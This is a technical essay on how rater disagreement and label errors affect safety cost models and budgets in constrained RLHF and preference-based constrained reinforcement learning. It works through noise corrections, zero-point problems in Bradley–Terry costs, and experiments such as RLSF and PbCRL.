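In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found both mistakes and real differences of opinion in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each read the same 350 chatbot conversations and judged whether the chatbot's response was safe. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the *user* wrote something harmful, even when the chatbot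 responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, which the instructions neither allowed nor ruled out. Labels also differed between groups. In one conversation where the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe, as possible medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less tended to call it safe.

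### Disagreement as noise and as information

Most projects treat disagreement between raters as noise. They collect several labels for each item and keep only the most common one. This makes sense when the question has a right answer. Whether a dose is above the recommended maximum doesn't depend on the rater's values, so if two raters disagree, one of them has made a mistake. A majority label also provides the single number that a constraint compares with its budget.

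The argument for treating disagreement as information is that some questions have no right answer. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from the observable to the subjective. They treat disagreement as error when raters record something anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document. They would keep and analyse it when the judgement draws on the rater's own beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. They also retell a warning against forcing raters to agree, in which a research team worked hard for consistent labels when sorting television programmes by violence. The team ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series, and few viewers would have agreed with that.

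In practice it is hard to tell genuine disagreement from labelling error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges that, with three raters per post, a two-to-one split could mean that one person has a lower threshold for offence or misread the post. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats disagreement about AI harm as reflecting diverse values. But even Kraus and Kroll, who favour keeping disagreement in subjective tasks, warn that some of it will come from inattention and unclear instructions.

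A developer could keep the information by using the share of raters who object as the cost, so an answer that three raters in ten reject has a cost of 0.3. The budget would then limit the average share of raters who object, and an average of 1% could come from one answer in a hundred that everyone rejects or from one in ten that a tenth of raters reject. For the medical assistant, the majority label seems right for doses and drug interactions. For the tea, somebody has to decide whose threshold the limit should enforce, and under a majority vote that depends on who happened to be in the rating pool.

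### From the recorded rate to the true rate

Let $h$ be the share of answers that careful raters would call harmful, $a$ the probability that a harmful answer gets a "harmless" label, and $b$ the probability that a harmless answer gets a "harmful" label. "Harmful" labels come from both groups, so their share is

$$p=(1-a)\,h+b\,(1-h).$$

In the medical example $h$ is 2%. If $a$ and $b$ are both 5%, then 10,000 answers from the reference policy give:

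| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The recorded rate is 6.8%, more than three times the true rate, and only 190 of the 680 "harmful" labels (28%) are correct. Harmless answers are so common that mislabeling a small fraction of them produces more "harmful" labels than all the harmful answers do.

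These labels would also make a perfect classifier look bad. It would flag the 200 harmful answers and nothing else, but anyone who checked it against the recorded labels would find that it had caught only 190 of the 680 answers labeled harmful, and might train it further.

To recover the true rate, rewrite the equation as $p=b+(1-a-b)\,h$, subtract $b$ and divide:

$$h=\frac{p-b}{1-a-b}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. With the correct flip rate, it gives (0.068 − 0.05)/0.9, which is 2%. The developer, however, doesn't know the flip rate, and the result changes quickly with the value they assume:

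| Assumed flip rate | Corrected harmful rate |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0.9% |
| 7% | −0.2% |

A developer who assumes 6% would get an estimate of 0.9% and conclude that the assistant meets its 1% budget, although it gives twice as many harmful answers as the budget allows. That estimate looks plausible, whereas assuming 7% gives an impossible result, which at least shows that the assumption is wrong.

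The flip rate has to be estimated from a calibration set, a sample whose correct labels are known, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains for language models that act as judges. Suppose the developer rechecks 1,000 labels and finds 50 mistakes. The 95% confidence interval for the flip rate is about 3.6% to 6.4%, so the corrected harmful rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3.5%. To estimate the corrected harmful rate to within half a percentage point, the developer would have to recheck more than 8,000 labels.

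The correction can fail when labels are very noisy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. At a flip rate of 40% in both directions, the denominator is 0.2, which multiplies any sampling error in $p$ by five. At 50%, the denominator is zero because the labels no longer depend on actual safety.

When harm is rare, false alarms affect the recorded rate much more than misses do. Raising $a$ from 5% to 15% in the medical example would lower the recorded rate by 0.2 percentage points, whereas the same change in $b$ would raise it by 9.8. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, face this problem every day at Pinterest, where they use a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks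 the rules. If that share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, but apply the correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the medical example, the false-alarm rate is almost three-quarters of the measured rate.

Dobi and colleagues also draw their validation items the same way as their main sample, because content people see often may be harder to label than content they rarely see. Flip rates, like the classifier's error rates, can therefore change when training changes the assistant's answers.

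### What a classifier learns from flipped labels

The formula for the average also works for a single answer. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a careful rater would call a given answer harmful. If labels flip at random with probability $\rho$ in both directions, the probability that the *recorded* label is "harmful" is

$$\bar\eta=(1-2\rho)\,\eta+\rho,$$

as *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) sets out. Subtracting a half from both sides gives

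$$\bar\eta-\tfrac12=(1-2\rho)\bigl(\eta-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

As long as $\rho$ is below 50%, the two sides have the same sign. An answer that is more likely harmful than not therefore still has a more than 50% chance of being labeled harmful, and the order of the answers from least to most harmful doesn't change. With enough data, a classifier that flags everything above 50% would make the same decisions as if it had learned from perfect labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves a similar result for neural networks.

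The predicted probabilities are wrong, however. At a flip rate of 5%, the predicted probability of harm is 5% for an answer that is certainly harmless and 95% for one that is certainly harmful. This matters if the developer constrains the average predicted probability instead of the share of flagged answers. No policy could bring that average below 5%, even by giving only harmless answers, so a budget of 1% would be impossible to meet and the Lagrange multiplier would keep rising. The developer could relax the budget to 5.9%, the average that a true rate of 1% would produce with these labels, but they would need to know the flip rate to calculate it.

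Label noise also limits scores like the one in Safe RLHF. A cost model trained only on safe/unsafe labels learns the log-odds that a response is labelled harmful. If 5% of labels were flipped at random, a perfect fit would keep every score between −2.94 and +2.94, so no policy could reach an average of −3, the budget in the last two Safe RLHF rounds. Safe RLHF's cost model also learned from rankings, so this exact limit doesn't apply to it, but label noise still pulls its scores towards zero.

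One-sided errors move the decision boundary. Suppose raters miss 30% of harmful answers and never flag a harmless one. An answer that careful raters would call harmful 70% of the time then gets a "harmful" label only 49% of the time, so a classifier with a 50% cut-off doesn't flag it. The classifier would flag only answers that careful raters would call harmful more than 71% of the time. More data wouldn't help, because the classifier would learn the raters' bias more precisely.

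Correcting for a single flip rate doesn't work well when the rate varies from item to item. Pan and colleagues took the severity ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF as correct, turned them into safe/unsafe labels, and flipped some at rates that differed between items. They kept 5% of the data clean. A model trained directly on the noisy labels explained 65% of the variance in the clean test labels. Correcting for a single flip rate raised this to 69%, and estimating a separate rate for each item, using the clean 5% as a guide, raised it to 80%.

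Pan and colleagues then trained chat models against these reward models. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 0.665 after training against the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 after training against the corrected one. Scores also improved on two other tests and with a second chat model. The noise was artificial and the training had no explicit budget, but the experiment shows that label errors carried through to the behaviour of the trained chat models.

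### How often safety labels are wrong

Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the answers. Oesterling and colleagues expect human raters to disagree more often, because earlier work found that models disagree less than people do on such tasks.

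The rate at which two raters disagree differs from the rate at which each one flips a label. If each rater independently makes mistakes with probability $\rho$, they disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability $2\rho(1-\rho)$. Disagreement of 10% to 20% therefore corresponds to flip rates of about 5% to 11%, so the 5% in the medical example is at the low end. The calculation leaves out any mistake that both raters make, because they then agree.

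*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) checked the labels of 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, another common safety dataset, by having people label them again. Six students judged whether each prompt was harmful without seeing the original label. They agreed with the original label 72.5% of the time, changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of prompts labeled harmful rose by only 2.9 percentage points even though more than a quarter of the labels changed.

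That quarter applies only to prompts that Ferrao and colleagues chose because they were hard for a group of classifiers to label, so it is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The students also agreed only moderately with one another. Still, the new labels seem to be better. Training the same classifier on the same prompts with the new labels instead of the old ones raised its average score on other datasets from 0.800 to 0.811. Many of the changes involved prompts written to disguise their purpose. The label went from safe to harmful for 18.7% of these prompts, compared with 7.0% of the ordinary ones. Errors of this kind depend on the item and are most common when someone is trying to cause them.

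Other benchmarks may err in the opposite direction, by labeling safe content as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a safety classifier and reviews its disagreements with public benchmarks. When the benchmark labeled an item harmful and the classifier labeled it safe, the developers judged the benchmark label wrong 77% of the time. In the reverse case, they judged it wrong only 3% of the time. They attribute the difference to annotators who label borderline material harmful out of caution. But they were reviewing their own product's apparent mistakes against their own definition of harm, so the 77% is weak evidence of how often the labels are wrong.

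Correct labels can also mislead someone who reads them as answers to a different question. Each pair in PKU-SafeRLHF has a label for the safer of two answers, which can still be harmful, and people often train models to imitate the safer one. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini judge 43,452 pairs, and it rated 82.2% of the "safer" answers unsafe. When they kept only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, 16% of the data remained. The exact figure of 82.2% is uncertain, because the judge applied its own definition of harm and had agreed with people on 93.0% of a separate set of 200 responses.

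### Whether ranking accuracy is the right test

An earlier result seems to make label errors less worrying, because reward models tolerated a great deal of noise. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four preference datasets after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. They concluded that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped, though their results show some loss before that. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and the dataset. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF kept 85%.

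Accuracy here means how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, and random flips leave that order intact. Suppose careful raters prefer one answer to another 90% of the time. If 30% of labels are flipped, the recorded preference falls to 66%. This is still a majority, so a model that fits the data perfectly ranks the pair correctly, but the difference between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. Shen and colleagues saw this in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they added noise.

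Choosing the better of two answers requires only their order, but a safety limit also depends on the level of the learned cost. If 30% of safe/unsafe labels are flipped at random, an assistant that gives harmful answers 2% of the time would appear to give them 30.8% of the time, even though a classifier could still rank every answer correctly. Random flips are the mildest case. If raters consistently overlook one type of harmful answer, a model can rank nearly all pairs correctly and still score that type as safe.

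The behaviour of the trained policy is a better test than ranking accuracy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how often a trained model's answers beat a baseline. Ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The study's three types of noise did similar damage at the same rate, which counts against random flips being especially mild, at least for overall quality. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), with 40% of preferences flipped, a small model beat its starting point 62% of the time after ordinary training and 71% of the time after training that corrected for the noise. Three human judges found a smaller gap in the same direction, about 63% versus 68%.

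So noise that barely changes a ranking can still change what a model does. But these win rates don't count the harmful answers that a cost model scores as safe. To count them, the developer needs trusted labels on the answers that the cost model scores as safe.

### When errors can only overstate the cost

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a method of learning from labels that, in one setting, errs only on the safe side. The method, reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), is for robots and simulated vehicles, whose behaviour is a long series of states. Judging every state separately takes a lot of work, so an evaluator judges whole segments and calls a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.

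The algorithm then has to work out which states were to blame. The natural approach treats the probability that a segment is safe as the product of the probabilities for its states, but over a long segment this product collapses towards zero and training becomes unstable. RLSF simply gives every state the label of its segment. If $n_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ count how often state $s$ appears in segments with each label, the best estimate of the probability that $s$ is safe is

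$$p(s)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s)}.$$

The learned cost of the state is 1 if $p(s)$ is below one half, and 0 otherwise. (Strictly, the method scores a state together with the action taken in it.)

Suppose a warehouse robot must stay out of the forklift lane and reaches the lane through a doorway. The doorway is safe, but if seven of the ten segments that include it continue into the lane, $p$ is 0.3 and the doorway gets a cost of 1. This is a false alarm. The lane itself can't get a cost of 0, because every segment that includes it is unsafe. The general argument has four steps:

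1. Every segment that contains an unsafe state has the label "unsafe".
2. An unsafe state therefore never appears in a "safe" segment, so $p$ is 0 and its learned cost is 1, the same as its true cost.
3. A safe state has a true cost of 0 and a learned cost of 0 or 1.
4. The learned cost of a state is thus never lower than its true cost, and the same goes for the total over any run.

If the learned cost never underestimates the true cost, a policy that keeps its learned cost within the budget also keeps its true cost within the budget. The medical assistant's classifier could err in both directions, so a learned cost within the budget did not guarantee that the true cost was too.

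Overestimating the cost lowers performance, since the robot may avoid harmless doorways. In one simulated task, where a car had to drive in a circle without crossing a boundary, RLSF earned an average reward of 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run of a method that knew the true cost. Chirra and colleagues tried raising the budget by a fixed amount to compensate for the false alarms. This improved performance, but the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

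The proof needs two things from the data. First, no segment with an unsafe state may be labelled "safe". Wrong "unsafe" labels don't weaken the guarantee because they only add false alarms. Second, every state must appear in at least one labelled segment. Otherwise the formula divides zero by zero, and the neural network that approximates it can only extrapolate. Even for states in the data, the network must reproduce the formula's result.

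A single wrong "safe" label can break the first condition. If the forklift lane appears in one labelled segment and the evaluator misses it, $p$ is 1 and the lane has no cost. If it appears in two segments and the evaluator misses it once, $p$ is exactly one half, which isn't *below* one half, so again the lane has no cost. The next table assumes that an evaluator wrongly passes 5% of unsafe segments, independently each time, and that the lane appears once in each segment:

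| Labelled segments containing the unsafe state | Wrong "safe" labels needed to hide it | Chance that it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4% |

Once the lane is hidden, the learned cost puts no limit on how long the robot spends there.

Chirra and colleagues reduce the evaluator's work by showing only runs that contain new states and asking for fewer labels as new states become rare. This helps with coverage, but it may leave some states with only one or two labels, where a single mistake does the most damage. Their experiments could not reveal this problem because a script generated error-free feedback from the true cost. With that feedback, RLSF worked well and came within about 80% of the best run trained with the true cost in 7 of 11 tasks. In one task its average cost was 41.25 against a limit of 40, and the method given the true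 cost also exceeded the limit. The guarantee covers policies that meet the learned budget, and training doesn't always find one.

### Repeated labelling

The table also shows why developers ask several people to label the same item. If three raters each make independent mistakes with probability $\rho$, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong, which has probability

$$3\rho^2(1-\rho)+\rho^3.$$

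If three raters each flip 5% of labels independently, their majority vote is wrong about 0.7% of the time. In the medical example, the recorded harmful rate would fall from 6.8% to 2.7%, and 74% of the "harmful" labels would be right instead of 28%. With five raters, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time, and the recorded rate is 2.1%. Labelling everything three times costs three times as much, so it may be better to spend the money on doubtful cases. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three language models relabelled items from nine safety datasets. The labels stood for the 20,133 items on which all three models agreed, and people decided the other 12,327.

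Both approaches rely on mistakes being independent. Suppose 1% of the medical answers mislead every rater, and that on the rest each rater errs 4% of the time. A single label is still wrong about 5% of the time, but a majority of three is wrong 1.5% of the time, twice as often as the formula predicts. Adding more raters can't bring the error rate below 1%. Checking only the disputed items would miss the shared mistakes, because the raters all agree on those answers.

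If raters' shared mistakes are all harmful answers labeled safe, they can hide a violation of the budget. Suppose 100 of the 200 harmful answers in a set of 10,000 contain a wrong unit that every rater misses, and raters label everything else correctly. The vote is unanimous on every answer and the recorded harmful rate is exactly 1%, so the assistant seems to meet its budget before any training. Checking the doses in a random sample of 500 approved answers against a reference book would probably reveal around five harmful ones.

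## Why comparisons alone do not fix a safety limit

Even if raters never make a mistake, comparisons between answers can still leave a safety limit undefined, because the limit depends on the level of the costs as well as their order.

### The missing zero point

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater judges answer $A$ more harmful than answer $B$ is

$$P(A\text{ more harmful than }B)=\sigma\bigl(C(A)-C(B)\bigr)=\frac{e^{C(A)}}{e^{C(A)}+e^{C(B)}},$$

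where $C$ is the learned cost. Adding a constant $k$ to every cost multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^k$, so the probability stays the same. The average cost, however, rises by $k$.

Suppose a developer has raters compare three answers to a question about paracetamol, and wants an average cost of zero or less. Two cost models fit the comparisons:

| Recommended dose | Cost, model 1 | Cost, model 2 |
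|---|---|---|
| Correct | −4 | −1 |
| Slightly over the maximum | −1 | 2 |
| Twice the maximum | 2 | 5 |
| Average | −1 | 2 |

Both models predict that raters will judge the double dose more harmful than the slight overdose 95% of the time, and their predictions for the other pairs also match, so more comparisons could not distinguish the models. But if the assistant gives the three answers equally often, it meets the limit under model 1 and breaks it under model 2.

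In ordinary RLHF, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward. But with a safety constraint, adding 3 to every cost has the same effect as lowering the budget by 3.

For language models, raters compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. A cost model could add 3 to the cost of every answer about paracetamol and subtract 3 from the cost of every answer about insulin without changing its predictions of which answer raters will choose. As long as the mix of prompts stays the same, these constants shift the average learned cost by a fixed amount. If users start asking more about insulin, the average falls even though the answers are no safer.

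The unit of cost also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. If two answers differ in cost by 1, raters pick the more harmful one 73% of the time. If clearer instructions raised that to 88%, the difference would double to 2, but the answers would be as harmful as before.

### How safe/unsafe labels set the zero

Safe RLHF added safe/unsafe labels, which act as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the border. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) applies the same idea to robots. It assigns a learned cost of zero to an imaginary run whose true cost is exactly the budget $d$. The probability that a run with learned cost $C$ is safe is then $\sigma(-C)$, and the limit on the average learned cost is zero for any $d$.

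It is easiest to see what label errors do to the zero point if comparisons have already settled the differences between scores and only the constant $k$ is left to fit. The best-fitting $k$ makes the predicted number of "harmful" labels equal to the recorded number:

$$\sum_i \sigma(C_i+k)=\text{number of ``harmful'' labels}.$$

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of answers with scores of −2, 0 and 2. Careful raters would call 12%, 50% and 88% of them harmful, respectively, or half overall. If the actual raters miss 30% of the harmful answers, only 35% of the labels are "harmful", and the best fit lowers every score by about one point. An assistant whose average score should be 0.9 would then appear to meet a limit of zero.

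Random flips do less damage here and can make the learned constraint stricter. With scores of −4, −2 and 0, most answers are harmless, so flipping 5% of the labels creates more false "harmful" labels than false "harmless" ones. As a result, the best fit raises every score by about 0.2.

### The threshold in HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues used the standard Bradley–Terry model for HC-RLHF's cost model, so it has no such labels to set its zero. They still count an answer as harmful if its cost is above 0. By that measure, 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers were safe, depending on the language model and on whether the answer had a higher reward than Safe RLHF's.

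The formula implies that these percentages depend on an arbitrary constant, although Chittepu and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. In a typical network, the last layer adds a constant to every score. This constant cancels out of every difference, so its value does not affect how well the model fits the comparisons, and it may stay near its starting value during training. Suppose a candidate policy passes the safety test with an upper bound of −0.5. Adding 1 to every cost would not change the cost model's fit to the comparisons, but it would raise the bound to 0.5, and the algorithm would return "No Solution Found".

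The comparisons between HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF don't have this weakness, because both methods used the same cost model and a shift would affect them equally. The developer could also correct the threshold by collecting safe/unsafe labels for only a few hundred answers, finding the score at which raters call half of the answers harmful, and subtracting that score from every cost.

### The right order with the wrong average

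A correct zero point still doesn't guarantee a correct average. Suppose a robot makes ten runs. Nine have a true cost of 1 and one has a true cost of 60, so the average is 6.9, over a budget of 5. A cost model that gets the nine ordinary runs right but gives the worst one a cost of 12 puts the average at 2.1, within the budget.

Comparisons hardly distinguish the true costs from the learned ones. Under the learned costs, the worst run and an ordinary one differ by 11, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a rater will choose wrongly about once in 60,000 comparisons. Under the true costs, they differ by 59, and the model predicts practically no errors. If a rater judged all 1,000 such pairs correctly, that result would be less than 2% more likely under the true costs than under the learned ones.

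Safe/unsafe labels don't help much either. A learned cost of 12 is 7 points over the budget, so the model already predicts an "unsafe" label with 99.9% probability. Raising the cost to 60 would barely improve the fit, so training does little to raise it.

Comparisons would provide more information if the robot had also made runs with costs of 13, 14 and so on up to 60. Raters would then mistakenly pick the lower-cost run of two neighbours about 27% of the time, and that error rate would show that the neighbours' costs differ by one point. This works only if raters make mistakes at the rate the model assumes. If a rater always picked the higher-cost run, the choices would show the order of the runs but not how far apart their costs are.

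### Heavy-tailed costs and the dead zone

Li and colleagues argue that occasional runs with very high cost are normal in safety problems because one failure leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position afterwards, so it may collide again. The resulting cost distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most runs have a low cost and a few have a very high one. They found that the standard comparison model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution, which understates the average cost. In a sample of 5,000 runs from one navigation task, the true average was over the limit, but the learned average was under it.

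Their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), changes the safe/unsafe part of the loss to

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\epsilon\log\sigma(-C)+(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(C-\delta)\bigr],$$

where $\epsilon$ is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. The new term $\delta$ is the width of a *dead zone* above zero. An unsafe run now has to score well above $\delta$, not just above zero, to make its loss small. For an unsafe run with a score of 1, the upward push on the score is 0.27 under the standard loss and 0.50 with $\delta=1$.

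Li and colleagues prove that, given the same starting point and learning rate, an unsafe run's learned cost is higher with the dead zone at every step of training. They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier right tail. But under the same assumptions, the dead zone raises the cost by at most $\delta$. The dead-zone score minus $\delta$ follows the same update rule as the standard score but starts lower, so it never exceeds the standard score. In the ten-run example, a dead zone of 1 would raise the worst run's cost from 12 to less than 13 and the average from 2.1 to less than 2.2.

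The proof treats each run's cost as a separate number, whereas the actual model assigns a cost to each step and adds them up. If training raises the cost of a collision, the total cost rises far more for a run with sixty collisions than for a run with one. This may be why the method worked better in the experiments than the proof suggests.

PbCRL also recalibrates the dead zone during training. Periodically, raters label a small batch of runs from the current policy, and the algorithm adjusts $\delta$ to bring the share of runs with a learned cost above zero closer to the share that raters call unsafe. This corrects for changes in the policy's behaviour, but it matches the *number* of violations, not their size. In the ten-run example, both shares are 10%, so recalibration would leave the learned average at 2.1.

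A third term in the loss encourages the cost model to spread out its scores, because nearly equal scores give the policy little guidance. In one task, removing this term left the final true cost almost unchanged (18.4 versus 18.5) but lowered the reward from 23.4 to 20.7. The cost also fell more slowly without the term, reaching 24.8 halfway through training, compared with 18.4 with it.

### PbCRL in simulated robot tasks

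Li and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gymnasium. In three navigation tasks, a small robot had to reach a target (Goal), push a box to one (Push) or press the right button (Button). Each collision incurred a cost of 1, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. A script produced the comparisons and labels from the true cost. Every method that learned the cost was allowed 20,000 queries. PbCRL used 18,000 before policy training and 2,000 during it.

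The standard comparison model used Safe RLHF's approach, including the safe/unsafe labels, so its zero point was not missing. The experiment also included RLSF, which learns from judgements of whole segments, and a baseline that knew the true cost. The results are averages over five random seeds:

| Task (cost limit) | Measure | True-cost baseline | Standard comparison model | PbCRL | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
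| Goal (20) | True cost | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 8.20 |
| | Reward | 23.50 | 24.26 | 23.41 | 5.78 |
| Push (35) | True cost | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 20.05 |
| | Reward | 4.77 | 4.09 | 3.20 | 1.07 |
| Button (40) | True cost | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 4.26 |
| | Reward | 8.96 | 9.01 | 8.73 | −2.01 |

The standard model's policies exceeded the true limit by 20% to 35%. In Button, the average learned cost was −0.51, so the policy met the learned limit of zero, but its true cost was almost 11 over the true limit. In Push, the learned cost was 1.62, so part of the excess came from training that hadn't fully met the learned limit.

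PbCRL stayed within all three limits on average, with some loss of reward in Push. RLSF was far too cautious. In Goal, its learned cost was about 90 when the true cost was 8.20, and in Button it earned a negative reward.

Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In Button, the standard model was right 82% of the time and PbCRL's cost model 80%, but only the standard model led to a violation.

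The standard model did better on three other tasks, which limited the speed of simulated walking and running robots. With a limit of 5, its true costs were 5.58, 4.91 and 5.89, compared with 4.66, 4.62 and 4.85 for PbCRL. The standard model exceeded the limit on two of the tasks, both times by less than the variation between seeds.

To test the heavy-tail explanation, Li and colleagues used the 2-Wasserstein distance to measure how far each learned cost distribution was from the true one. In all three navigation tasks, PbCRL had the smallest distance and the smallest gap between true cost and limit. The results of a driving task fit the explanation less well. The distances were almost the same, 5.9 for PbCRL and 6.0 for the standard model, but of the two, only PbCRL met the limit, so something other than the overall shape of the distribution must have mattered there.

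The true cost depended heavily on the width of the dead zone. In Goal, where the limit was 20, it was 28.05 with no dead zone, 27.46 with a width of 0.1, 18.50 with a width of 1, and 16.49 with a width of 2. Li and colleagues could see that 1 was the best choice because they knew the true cost. A developer who needs to learn a cost model doesn't know it, and so has to rely on recalibration. The fresh labels helped. Without them, PbCRL's true cost was over the limit in both Goal (22.70) and Push (37.48).

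A simpler remedy would be to lower the limit. Li and colleagues ran all the tasks with a limit of 20, down from 35 in Push and 40 in Button. The standard model's true cost fell to about 28 in Push and 26 in Button, which is over the new limit but within the original ones. The reward fell from 4.09 to 1.90 in Push and from 9.01 to 1.97 in Button. The true-cost baseline lost a similar amount of reward, so 20 is a severe limit for these tasks. A smaller cut might have been enough, but choosing its size requires knowing how far off the learned cost is.

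The method's main weakness is its reliance on clean feedback. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes human judgements without noise or inconsistency. In an appendix they added errors to the preference labels in Goal and measured the distance from the true cost distribution again:

| Share of noisy labels | PbCRL | Standard comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 |
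| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 |

With 10% label noise, PbCRL's distance was close to the 38.9 it had with clean labels and no dead zone. In that clean-label setting, the policy ended up about 8 over its limit. The appendix gives only distances for the noisy runs, so we can't tell whether those policies broke the limit too. The similarity is still worrying, since human safety labels may well be wrong 10% of the time.

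Li and colleagues also tried PbCRL on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with data from Safe RLHF. Judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1% on harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. They call the experiment preliminary, and they did not measure true cost. The argument about cascading failures also fits single answers less naturally than long runs, though it would apply to the medical assistant if the cost accounted for severity.

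### The case for absolute labels

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* trains its cost model only on safe/unsafe labels, without comparisons. The paper objects that when raters compare two harmless answers, they have to mark one as more harmful, and training then raises that answer's cost. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k(k-1)/2$ possible comparisons but only $k$ labels. The paper argues that as $k$ grows, the comparisons outweigh the labels, and the model can give a safe answer a cost above zero.

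It supports this with a small calculation. Two answers are both labelled safe, but raters always judge the second more harmful. The first has a fixed score of −0.9. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the best score $C$ for the second answer satisfies

$$N\bigl(1-\sigma(C+0.9)\bigr)=K\,\sigma(C).$$

Five answers give ten comparisons and five labels. When the number of comparisons $N$ is about twice the number of labels $K$, as it is here, the solution is $C=0.1$, so the model classifies a safe answer as unsafe.

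However, the calculation doesn't match the Safe RLHF loss, which counts the labels of both answers in every comparison. An answer that appears in ten comparisons therefore has its label counted ten times. With $N=K$, the solution is about −0.45, so the answer is still scored as safe.

The result also depends on holding the first answer's score at −0.9. If both scores can move, the model can satisfy both the labels and the comparisons, for example with scores of −15 and −5. The loss alone doesn't cause a conflict, but a real network can't adjust every score independently, so satisfying the labels may still conflict with satisfying the comparisons.

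The paper's experiments suggest that Safe RLHF's cost model flags too many safe answers as unsafe. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, it classified only 94 as safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of those. The cost model trained on absolute labels classified 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model must therefore have flagged at least 628 answers that the experts judged safe.

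It is less clear that comparisons caused the errors. The new cost model learned from different data, 2,500 specially chosen examples, and the test prompts came from the same project. The paper also finds that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words, such as "dangerous" in an answer that refuses a request. A misplaced zero point would also produce many false alarms. Moving the cut-off would help to separate these explanations, because it would remove most of the errors if the zero point were wrong, but not if the model gave harmless refusals higher costs than harmful advice.

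Absolute labels also produce disagreements that comparisons avoid. Suppose two raters rank all medical answers in the same order, but the strict rater draws the line between safe and unsafe one point lower than the cost model does, and the lenient rater draws it one point higher. For an answer with a score of zero, the strict rater says "harmful" 73% of the time and the lenient rater 27% of the time. Their comparisons would still agree as often as the model predicts for any two raters, because a personal threshold cancels out just as the constant $k$ does. The zero point learned from absolute labels therefore depends on how many strict and lenient raters the developer hired.

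Raters also disagree when they compare answers. In Safe RLHF, raters agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time. Choosing between two harmless answers can be harder than recognizing that both are harmless.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* handles disagreement with a strict rule that an answer is unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's intention. The rule should make labels more consistent, but it also imposes a label in some cases where people have real grounds to disagree. An answer that states the lethal dose of a common drug would be labeled unsafe even if a nurse asked for it to prevent an overdose. The paper leaves answers that depend on intent for future work.

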